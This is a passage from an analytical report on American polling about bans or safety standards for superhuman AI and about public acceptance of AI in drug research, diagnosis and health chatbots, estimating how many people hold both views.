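The 30% is higher than the 21% who chose a ban in June, but the polls differ too much to show that support for a ban grew over the summer. Quinnipiac surveyed all adults rather than likely voters, and its question did not offer safety standards as an option. The option of slowing down is also vaguer than mandatory standards and offers less to someone whose main worry is losing control of AI.

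Quinnipiac's condition for ending the halt is also weaker. The June ban would last until research had proved more powerful systems safe, while Quinnipiac's halt would last until their safety "can be evaluated". A company could meet that condition by developing a good test, even before knowing whether its system would pass. Some of the 30% may therefore want reliable testing more than they want a ban.

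Because the four answers run from slowest to fastest, we can guess how people would vote if they had only two of the options by assuming that everyone whose favourite is missing would pick the nearest one left. Slowing down would then beat stopping by 66% to 30%, since people who want the current pace or a faster one would prefer slowing down to stopping. Slowing down would also beat the current pace by 77% to 19%.

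The result of a choice between stopping and the current pace is harder to predict, because it depends on the 47% who want to slow down. Support for stopping would be 30% if all of them preferred the current pace and 77% if all of them preferred to stop. Public First's poll for Politico earlier that month, which offered a pause or continued development, found 48% for the pause, near the middle of this range. A pollster can therefore report anything from a small minority to a large majority for stopping AI, without any change in what people want, by leaving out the most popular option. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), too, more people wanted to slow AI down than to stop it.

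### Safety standards at the cost of speed

Quinnipiac also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. In a separate question, 81% said safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% put innovation first, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

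Pollsters got similar results in 2025 when they asked people to choose between care and speed. In the Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if progress is slower, and 23% preferred rapid progress despite possible errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. A Fox News survey of registered voters gave a stronger reason to choose speed, staying ahead of countries like China, but 8 in 10 still favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 favoured rapid advancement, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025).

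Few people will choose errors over getting something right, so the Axios Harris result shows little about what they would give up for safety. Fox News' wording is fairer because it gives a reason to hurry that many people take seriously. According to El Balad, 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China in AI. At least half of all respondents must therefore have both called that competition important and put safety above staying at the forefront. The Associated Press-NORC Center's survey let people rate each goal separately. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, about half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China, the Los Angeles Times reports.

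Quinnipiac's question about standards has a different weakness. It presents slower development as a drawback, but 77% of the same respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop. At least 63% of all respondents both supported the standards and wanted a slower pace or a halt, so for them the slowdown was not a drawback. The 86% support is strong evidence that people want safety standards, but weak evidence that they would accept a real loss in return, because the question doesn't name a loss that most of them would mind. A delay in cancer treatment might be such a loss, since someone can want AI to develop more slowly in general and still be unwilling to wait longer for a drug.

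### A vote against having no rules, or for a conditional ban

The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% who chose a ban over no regulation as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". On this view, most of them chose a ban because it was the only option offered that would restrain AI companies, and they switched to standards when that option was available.

The survey's results by sex and age support this interpretation. When the alternative was no regulation, 68% of women and 58% of men chose the ban, as did 74% of voters aged 65 or older and 53% of those aged 35 to 49. When the alternative was standards, these differences almost disappeared, with 21% each of women, men and the older voters choosing the ban, and 20% of the younger ones. If women and older voters especially wanted a ban, they should have chosen it more often here too. They seem mainly to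 have disliked leaving AI unregulated.

The institute isn't neutral, since its own position lies between a ban and no rules. Its director, Daniel Colson, said in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* in 2024 that voters don't see stopping AI as an option and want "some third way". A poll that describes that third way in attractive terms will tend to find support for it. But Quinnipiac, using different wording, also found that most people preferred something between stopping and carrying on as before.

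A second interpretation is that strict standards are a conditional ban. The June survey's standards would require advanced models to have guardrails that keep them from evading human control. If nobody knows how to build such guardrails for a superhuman system, nobody could legally deploy one, and the 66% who chose standards would get much of what a ban would provide. The standards would allow the system once somebody solved that problem, just as the ban would end once research had proved the system safe.

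How much the two policies overlap depends on who decides whether a system is safe enough, and when. Under a ban, building the system is illegal until someone proves that it would be safe. Under standards, a company can start building but has to show at some point that the system meets the requirements. Standards could restrict companies very little if they check their own work, but come close to a ban if a regulator can refuse permission before training begins.

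Most voters seem to want a regulator with real power. In the June survey, they preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required review before release to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. They also preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs to light-touch oversight by 68% to 20%. Drug companies cannot sell a new drug until the regulator approves it, so people who want the same for AI are asking for a ban on each model until it passes. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, found that 80% support federal authority to block a risky system.

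None of these questions addresses the period between building a system and releasing it. Under drug-style review before release, a company could build a superhuman system and then apply for permission to release it. Campaigners for a ban worry that such a system could escape control before the company applies, and the review would come too late to prevent that.

The 66% are also hard to count as hidden supporters of a ban, because they turned down a conditional one. The ban in the survey was explicitly temporary, so they can't have objected to its being permanent. Many probably objected to its breadth, because it covered every system more powerful than today's, including the next version of products they use. The next question is whether people prefer standards to a ban that covers only superhuman systems and lasts until someone can show how to control them. The 82% suggests that such a ban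 would get more support than 21%, but the survey did not offer it as an alternative to standards.

For medical AI, the choice of policy matters more than the label. Standards would let a hospital or drug company use a more powerful general model once the model met the requirements, so they would not need a medical exemption, as the June ban would. A voter who wants tight control of superhuman AI and better medical tools may therefore find standards the easier way to get both, and could be among the 66% for that reason.

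The most relevant comparison for a politician depends on what the other side proposes. The 68% who supported the Sanders–Casar bill in September were not offered a rival bill. At the end of that month, President Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary safety measures without new binding federal rules, as El Balad notes. If an opponent defends that arrangement, the closest evidence is the 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation, although voluntary measures may be more popular than no rules. The bill's sponsors would find it much harder to beat an opponent who proposed mandatory review of every new model.

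## Surveys on AI in drug research, diagnosis and treatment

Pollsters have tested whether a majority wants medical AI, without mentioning a ban, by asking two kinds of question. In the first, they ask what role AI should play in society, for example in developing new medicines. In the second, they ask people to imagine being the patient of a doctor who uses AI to read scans or choose a treatment. Americans are much more favourable towards AI when asked the first kind of question. One likely reason is that a new drug has to pass trials before anyone can buy it, however its maker found it, whereas the doctor may be the only one who can catch a machine's wrong diagnosis.

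### What role AI should play in society

In June 2025 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, asked 5,023 Americans how much of a role AI should play in ten areas of life. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% wanted AI to play at least a small role in developing new medicines. The respondents belong to a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, so this is a probability sample, unlike the samples in the polls that asked only about banning superhuman AI.

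Each respondent saw only five of the ten areas, so the 66% comes from 2,505 people. Pew gives a margin of error of 1.6 points for the full sample, or about 2.3 points for half the sample. The topline, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), reports separate figures for people who want AI to play a big role and those who want it to play a small one.

| Area | Big role | Small role | No role | Not sure |
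|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% | 14% |
| Searching for financial crimes | 35% | 35% | 13% | 16% |
| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 32% | 38% | 15% | 14% |
| Developing new medicines | 31% | 35% | 18% | 16% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23% | 38% | 22% | 17% |
| Providing mental health support | 11% | 34% | 36% | 18% |
| Selecting jurors | 5% | 28% | 47% | 19% |
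| Deciding how to govern the country | 4% | 23% | 60% | 13% |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3% | 16% | 66% | 15% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% | 16% |

Support for AI in drug research is among the highest, close to that for weather forecasting, where 74% want AI to play a role and almost nobody has a reason to object. People seem to accept AI for sifting large amounts of data and reject it for personal or moral judgement, which suggests that the task matters more than whether it is medical. Mental health support is also health care, but only 46% want AI to play any role in it (the table's figures are rounded), and most of them want that role to be small.

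Although 66% said AI should play a role in drug research, slightly more of them chose a small role than a big one. The 31% who chose a big role is still a high figure for a public wary of AI. No area on the list did much better, since even weather forecasting got only 35% for a big role, and half of Pew's respondents in 2025 were more concerned than excited about AI in general.

Respondents who answered "a small role" could hold different views. One may be quite enthusiastic about a program that ranks molecules before chemists take over. Another may dislike the whole idea of using AI but think it unreasonable to forbid it. The first would lose nothing from a ban on superhuman AI as long as narrow tools remained legal, and the second wouldn't mind much either way. The people most likely to object to losing more powerful systems are probably among the 31%, though Pew didn't ask how powerful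 the AI should be. Early in the survey, Pew described AI as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, so respondents who kept that description in mind were not thinking of a machine that outperforms every chemist.

Few people bring up medicine on their own. In the same survey, 25% rated AI's benefits for society as high or very high, and Pew asked half of them to give the main reason in their own words. 13% named improvements to health, medicine and science, while 41% gave an answer about efficiency. If the other half would have answered similarly, about 3% of all adults both rate the benefits as high and give medicine or science as their main reason. Many more would presumably have mentioned medicine if Pew had asked for several reasons, or had asked the 41% who rated the benefits as medium. Still, people seem to express support for AI in drug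 research mostly when a pollster raises the subject, so a campaign that relied on this support would have to raise the subject too.

### When the doctor is one's own

In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Pew surveyed 11,004 Americans about AI in their own health care. According to IT-Online's *Americans uncomfortable with AI in healthcare* (2023), 60% would feel uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments, and 39% would feel comfortable.

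People in the same survey worried much more about AI's effect on their relationship with their provider than about mistakes, so fear of mistakes doesn't seem to be the main cause of their discomfort. 57% expected AI to make the relationship worse, and 13% expected it to get better. By comparison, 27% thought AI would increase the number of mistakes providers make, and 40% thought it would reduce them. If the relationship is what bothers patients, they would not welcome a superhuman diagnostic system any more than an average one.

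Comfort also depended on the task. CNN's *Most Americans are uncomfortable with artificial intelligence in health care, survey finds* (2023) reports that people were comfortable with AI that helps detect skin cancer. But about six in ten would not want AI-driven robots to perform parts of their surgery, and 79% would not want AI involved in their mental health care.

Three-quarters worried more that providers would adopt AI too fast, before understanding the risks to patients, while 23% worried more that providers would move too slowly and miss chances to improve patients' health. This suggests that voters may not turn against a ban on superhuman AI when they hear that it could delay medical AI. But the question was about adoption in clinics, where haste can hurt patients. People might be less willing to accept delays in the search for new drugs.

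Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. It found that 60% are uncomfortable with their doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments, 30% are comfortable and 10% are not sure. The share who are comfortable is 9 points lower than in Pew's 2022 survey, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The two answers in the 2022 survey add up to 99%, which leaves almost no room for people who weren't sure. If the unsure 10% had been forced to choose in 2026, discomfort could have been anywhere from 60% to 70%. The wording also changed from a doctor who "relied on" AI to one who "uses" it, which makes the doctor sound more in charge and should have reduced discomfort, all else being equal. Discomfort has probably grown a little since 2022, but these two surveys can't show by how much.

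Views on whether AI will help patients in general barely moved between 2022 and 2026. In 2022, 38% expected AI to lead to better health outcomes and 33% expected worse. In 2026, 37% expected better outcomes, 36% expected worse, and 26% expected little difference. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports a clearer decline over a shorter period. In a poll for Ohio State University's medical center, the share open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42%. Both results could be right if opinion improved after 2022 and then worsened, or if people became warier of AI in their own care without changing their minds about patients in general.

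The average in Pew's surveys was stable, but the views of younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share expecting better outcomes fell from 44% to 31%, and the share expecting worse ones rose from 29% to 45%. People aged 65 and over became more hopeful and are now the most hopeful age group, with 42% expecting better outcomes and 26% worse. Young adults use AI the most, so these results are evidence against the idea that familiarity with AI increases support for it.

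Income makes an even larger difference. Among upper-income adults, 55% expect better outcomes, compared with 25% of lower-income adults. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) reports a similar gap in personal comfort, at 43% and 22%. One possible reason is that richer patients expect AI to assist their doctor, while poorer patients expect it to replace theirs. Pew didn't ask about this, but the answers on who should have the final say suggest that the distinction would matter a lot.

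### Who has the final say

In its June 2026 survey, Pew also asked about eight specific tasks. For each, respondents could accept AI doing it alone, accept it if a human does a final review, or say they weren't open to it at all. The last column adds the two kinds of acceptance together.

| Task | AI alone | AI with a human's final review | Not open to AI | Open either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
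| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% | 78% |
| Scheduling an appointment | 29% | 44% | 18% | 73% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% | 70% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 13% | 56% | 23% | 69% |
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% | 66% |
| Explaining lab results | 8% | 53% | 31% | 61% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% | 50% |
| Deciding on an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% | 43% |

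A clear majority accepts AI that analyses scans, as long as a person checks the result. Opinion on AI diagnosis is much more evenly split, with half open to it in some form and 41% opposed even when a human makes the final decision. The two tasks overlap in practice, because a program that flags a tumour has done much of the diagnosing. The 16-point gap between them probably comes more from the word "diagnosis", which people associate with a doctor's judgement, than from any difference in what the machine does.

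The 41% reject AI diagnosis even with a human's final review, but CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* describes them as people who don't want AI to make a diagnosis "on its own". The share who do not accept AI diagnosing alone is 88%, because it also includes the 47% who insist on human review.

Being open to medical AI is also a weaker position than being comfortable with it. Half of the respondents were open to AI making a diagnosis, but 30% would be comfortable if their own doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments. So at least 20% were open to AI diagnosis but did not say they would be comfortable with their own doctor using AI. Similarly, 66% were open to AI analysing scans and 60% would be uncomfortable with their doctor using AI, so at least 26% held both views. A pollster could truthfully report from this survey either that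 two-thirds of Americans accept medical AI or that twice as many are uncomfortable with it as comfortable.

Pew's comfort question did not say whether the doctor could override the AI. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports on a survey of 5,330 adults by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America that did. It found that 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them, but only 9% would be comfortable without any review by a doctor. The 56% is far above Pew's 30%, even though Pew asked about doctors using AI, not AI making the decisions. The surveys differ in other ways too, but the override is the most plausible reason for most of the gap.

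Who makes the initial decision seems to matter less. For medical images, 53% would be comfortable with AI reviewing them subject to a doctor's override, and 52% with a doctor reviewing them with some help from AI. For medication, the corresponding figures were 49% and 45%.

### Even if the machine is more accurate

Demand for a human check seems to reflect more than a belief that today's AI makes mistakes, because most people say they would still want one if AI were proven more accurate. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked 1,397 adults to suppose it were proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. Asked whether they would rely solely on the AI, solely on a human or on both, 81% chose both, 14% chose a human alone and 3% chose AI alone. This poll also used a probability sample, reached by dialling random phone numbers, and has a margin of error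 of 3.3 points.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, takes the result as a sign of how little people trust AI. The result only partly supports that reading. Respondents were told that the AI is more accurate than a human, but not that it is more accurate alone than the two together. Two readers who make different mistakes can do better as a pair than either alone, so someone who cares only about accuracy could reasonably choose both. The combination also looks like the safe answer because the question mentions no drawback to it, such as a longer wait or a higher bill.

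The 14% who chose a human alone are better evidence of distrust, since they would give up a tool they had just heard was proven to be better. In households earning under $50,000, 20% made this choice, compared with 8% in those earning over $200,000. This fits the income gap in Pew's results.

A harder test would be to tell people that adding a human makes the result worse, which could turn out to be true. Fierce Healthcare's *53% of US adults feel they have no say* mentions an August 2026 piece in the medical journal JAMA suggesting that AI alone could eventually outperform both doctors and doctors working with AI on cognitive tasks. Patients would then have to choose between the best available diagnosis and one that a person has checked. We can't predict their choice from the 81%, because Quinnipiac's respondents could have both.

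A medical exemption for superhuman AI would raise the same difficulty. Most people accept medical AI only if a doctor reviews its output, and a doctor can review a marked-up scan by looking at it. If a superhuman system recommended a treatment for reasons no doctor could follow, a doctor could still approve or reject it, but would have little basis for deciding. People who insist on human review may therefore gain less from superhuman medical AI than its promoters suppose.

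In a separate question, Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more good or more harm in health care, and 43% expected more good while 45% expected more harm. Respondents were more optimistic about health care than about education (27% more good, 64% more harm) or people's day-to-day lives (34% to 55%). Because 84% chose an option that included AI for reading scans, at least 29% of adults would let a proven AI tool read their scans while expecting AI to do more harm than good in health care overall.

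The results for AI with and without a doctor's check are easier to compare side by side.

| Survey | Task | With a doctor or other human | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Reading scans, if AI is proven more accurate | 81% | 3% |
| Pew, June 2026 | Analysing scans | 60% | 6% |
| West Health-Gallup, 2026 | Reviewing medical images | 53% | 13% |
| West Health-Gallup, 2026 | Diagnosis or treatment decisions | 56% | 9% |
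| Pew, June 2026 | Making a diagnosis | 47% | 3% |
| West Health-Gallup, 2026 | Medication decisions | 49% | 11% |

Quinnipiac and Pew let people choose only one answer, so the column for AI with a human excludes those who chose AI alone. West Health-Gallup let respondents say they were comfortable with several arrangements, which may be why its shares for AI alone are higher. Support for supervised AI reading scans ranges from 53% to 81% depending on the question, and the 81% comes from a question in which the AI's accuracy was guaranteed. The shares for AI alone are low under every wording.

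Adjusting medication is among the tasks people are least willing to hand over to AI. In May 2026, 62.9% of 1,000 adults said they would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines, according to Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026). At most 37% would accept anything else, fewer than the 49% who were comfortable when a doctor could override the AI's decision.

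Opposition to AI acting alone may not be permanent. Pew's June 2025 survey asked people whether they would ever trust AI to make important decisions for them. The share answering no was 54%, down from 63% ten months earlier. All of those 9 points appear to have moved to "not sure", which rose from 23% to 33%, while the share answering yes stayed at 13%.

### Being told and being asked

Much of people's unease about AI in their own care is about control. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the topline for the June 2026 survey, 63% said they would like more say over whether AI is used in their health care, and 21% said they are comfortable with the say they have. Wanting more say doesn't necessarily mean wanting less AI, since a patient might use it to demand a second reading by a machine, but most of those who are uncomfortable with AI would presumably use it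 to refuse AI.

Many people also want more control over AI outside medicine. In Pew's survey a year earlier, 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives generally, almost the same share. The 63% is therefore weak evidence of attitudes toward medical AI in particular. It could just as well reflect a feeling that companies and institutions introduce AI without asking anyone.

In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72% of respondents say it is extremely or very important that providers tell them when using AI in their care. About eight in ten want to know if AI analyses their scans or makes a diagnosis, and 56% want to know even if it only schedules an appointment. Since scheduling has little effect on health, the last figure supports the view that people object to not being told about AI as well as to the technology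 itself.

In a June 2025 survey, Pew asked 2,518 people to imagine that a doctor gives them a promising treatment and they later find out AI recommended it. Of these, 45% said they would feel worse about what the doctor told them, 13% said they would feel better and 41% said their view wouldn't change. Some of the 45% might not have minded if the doctor had mentioned the AI at the start.

The scenario also has no comparison group, because everyone read the same version. Respondents had to predict their own reactions, which people do not always do accurately. In a randomised vignette experiment, each participant reads one of several versions of a story that differ in a single detail, such as whether the doctor used AI, and then rates the doctor. The difference between the groups' average ratings measures the effect of that detail without asking participants to predict it. Adding a version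 in which the doctor discloses the AI in advance would separate the effect of using AI from the effect of not disclosing it.

Only 16% of Americans say that a provider has used AI in their care, while 37% say none has and 46% aren't sure. But in the West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 clinicians, 89% had used AI for work in the past year, and more than half of primary care doctors had used it to review test results or images. Some of the people who told pollsters that they would be uncomfortable with a doctor who uses AI have probably already been treated by one.

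Doctors may underestimate how comfortable their patients are with AI. Only 36% of doctors thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI-driven decisions, while 56% of patients would be. Thompson calls this a gap of 20 points, but the two figures can't be subtracted, because one is a share of doctors and the other a share of patients. They do support the conclusion that most doctors misjudge how the majority of patients feel, at least when the doctor can override the AI.

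### Chatbots as medical AI

Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and a quarter use them to figure out what is causing their symptoms. The same survey found that only 3% are open to AI making a diagnosis on its own. So at least 22% of adults ask chatbots what might be causing their symptoms but are not open to AI making a diagnosis without human review.

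The two answers are compatible if people treat a chatbot's reply as information and a diagnosis as a decision. Someone with a sore knee can doubt the reply and see a doctor anyway. Among adults, 15% use chatbots to help decide whether to see a provider. Users have the control that patients say they lack when a hospital uses AI on them. Cost is also a factor, since 22% use chatbots to get free or inexpensive health information.

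Among people who use chatbots for health, 47% find the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% find it somewhat helpful. These figures are slightly inflated, because people who found a chatbot useless have probably stopped using one and so aren't counted. But only 29% of these users would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot.

Chatbots are general systems, so an exemption for narrow medical tools would not cover the next, more capable version of the chatbot that a quarter of adults consult about their symptoms. Voters who think of medical AI as something used in hospitals may not realise that the exemption would leave out the medical AI they use themselves.

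### How far "strong support" is accurate

In June 2025, about 2,500 Americans answered a question about AI's role in developing medicines. Of these, 66% wanted AI to have a role and 18% wanted it to have none, but fewer than a third wanted the role to be big. "Strong support for medical AI" is therefore a fair description of opinion on drug research if it means broad support, but misleading if it suggests enthusiasm. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from a single question asked before most of the events that made AI frightening in 2026.

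Public support for AI-assisted diagnosis is conditional. Majorities accept AI that reads scans under a doctor's supervision, and half accept AI that helps make a diagnosis. Many of these people would still be uneasy about it in their own care, and they want their doctor to tell them about its use and be able to overrule it. A campaigner who cites the 81% from Quinnipiac should add that the question assumed the AI had already proved more accurate than a human.

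The claim is false for AI acting alone. Between 3% and 13% of respondents accept AI acting alone for scans, diagnosis or medication, and no question wording comes close to changing that. A superhuman system would differ most from doctors' current tools when acting alone, so the popularity of medical AI could not be cited as support for an exemption that allowed this use.

These differences also limit how many people can hold the split view. If 63% of Americans support a ban on superhuman AI and 66% want AI to help develop medicines, then between 29% and 63% hold both opinions. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 42% would hold both. For AI diagnosis, which 50% accept, the minimum is only 13%.

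Group differences give mixed hints about where in that range the overlap falls. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, women were more likely than men to choose a ban over no regulation, but in Pew's survey that month they were less likely to expect AI to improve patients' health (31% versus 44%). That pattern would make the overlap smaller. The age pattern would make it larger, because people aged 65 and over were especially likely to choose the ban and were also the most hopeful about AI in medicine. Kikuchi and colleagues provide a more direct hint. They found that 21% of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who are more excited. Some people are therefore concerned about AI and still use it for health, but far fewer than if the two were unrelated.

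## Surveys that asked the same people about both

Combining polls of different people gives only a rough estimate of how many hold the split view. Asking the same people both questions removes one source of doubt. The Future of Life Institute published such a survey alongside the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm that ran it questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, reaching them by text message and through a panel.

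Respondents read a description of "expert-level AI", autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and rated reasons for and against developing it. They did the same for "superhuman AI", defined as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". This threshold is higher than the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. Both descriptions said that proponents expect benefits and critics warn of risks. The second also said that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have made some respondents warier.

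### Two results of 64%

Two different questions in the survey each produced a figure of 64%. One asked how superhuman AI should be developed, and its 64% combines the 30% of respondents who said never with the 34% who said only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. Another 16% accepted development under current conditions, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette classes a further 16% as "ambiguous", and the remaining 4% presumably weren't sure.

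The 34% may have chosen a less demanding condition than the Statement's. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the condition as "scientific agreement" that superhuman AI is safe and controllable, which is close to the Statement's wording. Bryson Gillette's summary mentions confirmation without saying who would have to give it, so someone satisfied with a company's own safety tests could have chosen that answer.

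The other 64% figure is the share who supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. This pause would start now, and it would stop much more because "advanced AI" covers expert-level systems as well as superhuman ones. As few as 28% of respondents may have given both answers, so the two results don't necessarily confirm each other.

The survey also found that only 5% wanted either technology developed "as quickly as possible". The other 95% include about 11% who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, along with everyone who was ambiguous or unsure, so it would be misleading to say that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superhuman AI. The 16% who accept current conditions are a better starting point than the 5% for estimating how many people would resist a ban.

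### Curing disease as a reason to build AI

Respondents rated seven possible benefits of expert-level AI as reasons to develop it. Curing diseases was the most popular, with 83% calling it a good reason and 8% a bad one. Education and health care for people regardless of where they live or what they earn came second, at 75%. For superhuman AI, the medical benefit was "ending disease, aging, and death", which 58% called a good reason and 22% a bad one.

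Neither result measures support for a narrow medical tool. The survey describes expert-level AI as able to diagnose and treat patients as well as specialist doctors do, but also to run companies, draft contracts and carry out research projects without human guidance. A respondent who wanted only a program that finds tumours could not say so. That person might call curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI, or a bad one because narrow tools could be used instead.

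The 83% probably reflects approval of the goal more than of the means. When Pew asked about AI's role in developing new medicines, without mentioning such a powerful system, 66% wanted AI to play a role. Support was 17 points higher for the autonomous all-round expert than for the unspecified AI in Pew's question, presumably because almost nobody objects to curing diseases. If people had been judging the technology, the autonomous expert should have been less popular.

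Bryson Gillette describes respondents as less enthusiastic about the benefits of superhuman AI than about those of expert-level AI. The drop from 83% to 58% for the medical goal seems to fit this, but the superhuman version of the goal also added ending aging and death, which some people don't want. Support barely differed for competing with other countries, a benefit that appeared in both lists under the same name. 60% called it a good reason for expert-level AI and 59% for superhuman AI. Most of the 25-point drop in the medical item may therefore come from adding aging and death. Among the respondents who knew most about AI, 91% approved of the medical goal for expert-level AI and 55% approved of the one for superhuman AI.

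In the survey, 67% called "solving all major scientific challenges" a good reason to develop superhuman AI. This was the closest item to a question about using superhuman AI to cure diseases, which would have been a better test of the split view.

### How many people must have given both answers

The published percentages limit how many respondents can have given any two answers. Of all respondents, 64% would hold back superhuman AI, either forever or until someone confirms that it is safe, and 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. Even if the other 36% all called it a good reason, they would make up only 36 of the 83 percentage points, so at least 47% of respondents must have given both answers.

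The overlap also can't be larger than the smaller share, in this case 64%. The table gives both limits for other pairs of answers. It also gives the overlap if the two opinions were unrelated, which is the product of the two shares.

| Would hold back | Medical answer | At least | If unrelated | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI, 64% | Curing diseases is a good reason for expert-level AI, 83% | 47% | 53% | 64% |
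| Superhuman AI, 64% | Ending disease, aging and death is a good reason for superhuman AI, 58% | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| Expert-level AI, 57% | Curing diseases is a good reason for expert-level AI, 83% | 40% | 47% | 57% |
| Superhuman AI for ever, 30% | Curing diseases is a good reason for expert-level AI, 83% | 13% | 25% | 30% |
| Superhuman AI for ever, 30% | Ending disease, aging and death is a good reason for superhuman AI, 58% | 0% | 17% | 30% |
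| Superhuman AI, 64% | AI should play a role in developing medicines (Pew), 66% | 30% | 42% | 64% |

In the third row, both answers concern expert-level AI. At least 40% of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop it and still wanted to forbid it or hold it back until it is proven safe. These answers are consistent, because someone can see a good reason to develop it and a stronger reason not to. In the same survey, 64% said that the risk of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI.

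The last row combines two surveys, so its numbers hold only if each survey would have found the same percentages among the other's respondents. Pew used a probability sample. Bryson Gillette reports that it selected all respondents at random, but doesn't say how people joined its panel. If the share of its respondents who wanted to hold back superhuman AI was 5 points too high, the minimum in the last row would fall from 30% to 25%.

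Sampling error affects the other rows as well. The survey's reported margin of error is 2.2 points for each percentage, so a minimum calculated by adding two percentages could be off by about 4 points. Even then, the first row's minimum would be above 40%.

Whether a majority holds the split view depends on which medical question is used. A majority is likely with the question about curing diseases with expert-level AI, which 83% approve of. The share holding both views would reach 50% even if support for holding back superhuman AI were much lower among those who approve (60%) than among everyone else (82%).

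With Pew's 66%, a majority would hold both views only if the pattern were reversed, and about 76% of the people who want AI to help develop medicines also supported a halt on superhuman AI, compared with 41% of the others. A gap that large in that direction would be surprising. More likely, a large minority holds both views, perhaps around 40%.

The limit is even lower for a permanent ban. Only 30% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, so at most 30% can hold that opinion along with any view of medical AI. Some of the 34% who would wait until safety is confirmed might accept a permanent ban if it were the only ban available, but this survey didn't include that question.

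### Where opponents of superhuman AI draw the line

In Bryson Gillette's report, 18% of the people who would hold back superhuman AI were ambiguous about expert-level AI or accepted its development under current conditions. They make up about 12% of all adults. Nearly all the rest, about 52% of adults, would hold back both technologies, and any others gave no opinion on expert-level AI.

Most people who object to superhuman AI also object to a general system that only matches human experts, even though the survey told them that such a system could diagnose and treat patients as well as a specialist. A politician who wanted to ban superhuman AI but let companies build expert-level general systems, partly for the sake of medicine, would be taking a position that only about one adult in eight clearly shares.

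The 18% suggests that people who oppose superhuman AI object to something broader than superhuman ability, perhaps to machines that work on their own or take over skilled jobs. It doesn't show that they oppose medical AI too. A respondent could reject a machine that replaces doctors, lawyers and managers and still welcome a narrow tool, such as a program that reads scans.

The objection does get stronger as the system becomes more powerful. For expert-level AI, 17% said it should never be developed and 40% said that development should halt until it is proven controllable and safe. For superhuman AI, the share saying never was 30%, nearly twice as high, while the share who would wait was 6 points lower. Acceptance hardly changed, at 17% for expert-level AI and 16% for superhuman AI. (Bryson Gillette's summary says that just under one in ten accept expert-level AI, but its tables give 17%,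 so the summary is probably a slip for one in five.)

Some answers also look careless. If about 52% would hold back both technologies and 57% would hold back expert-level AI, then around 5% would hold back the weaker system but not the stronger one. This is hard to make sense of, because a superhuman system could do everything an expert-level one can. The percentages are rounded, so the true figure may be slightly different, but it suggests that a few per cent of any overlap may be noise.

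### People who know more about AI

Bryson Gillette also grouped respondents by how many of 16 questions about current AI capabilities they answered correctly. People who scored higher were more likely to approve of the medical benefit and more likely to want superhuman AI held back.

| Knowledge score | Share of adults | Would hold back superhuman AI | Curing diseases is a good reason for expert-level AI | Both answers |
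|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (12–16 correct) | 24% | 72% | 91% | 63% to 72% |
| Moderate (8–11 correct) | 61% | 64% | 83% | 47% to 64% |
| Low (0–7 correct) | 15% | 49% | 68% | 17% to 49% |

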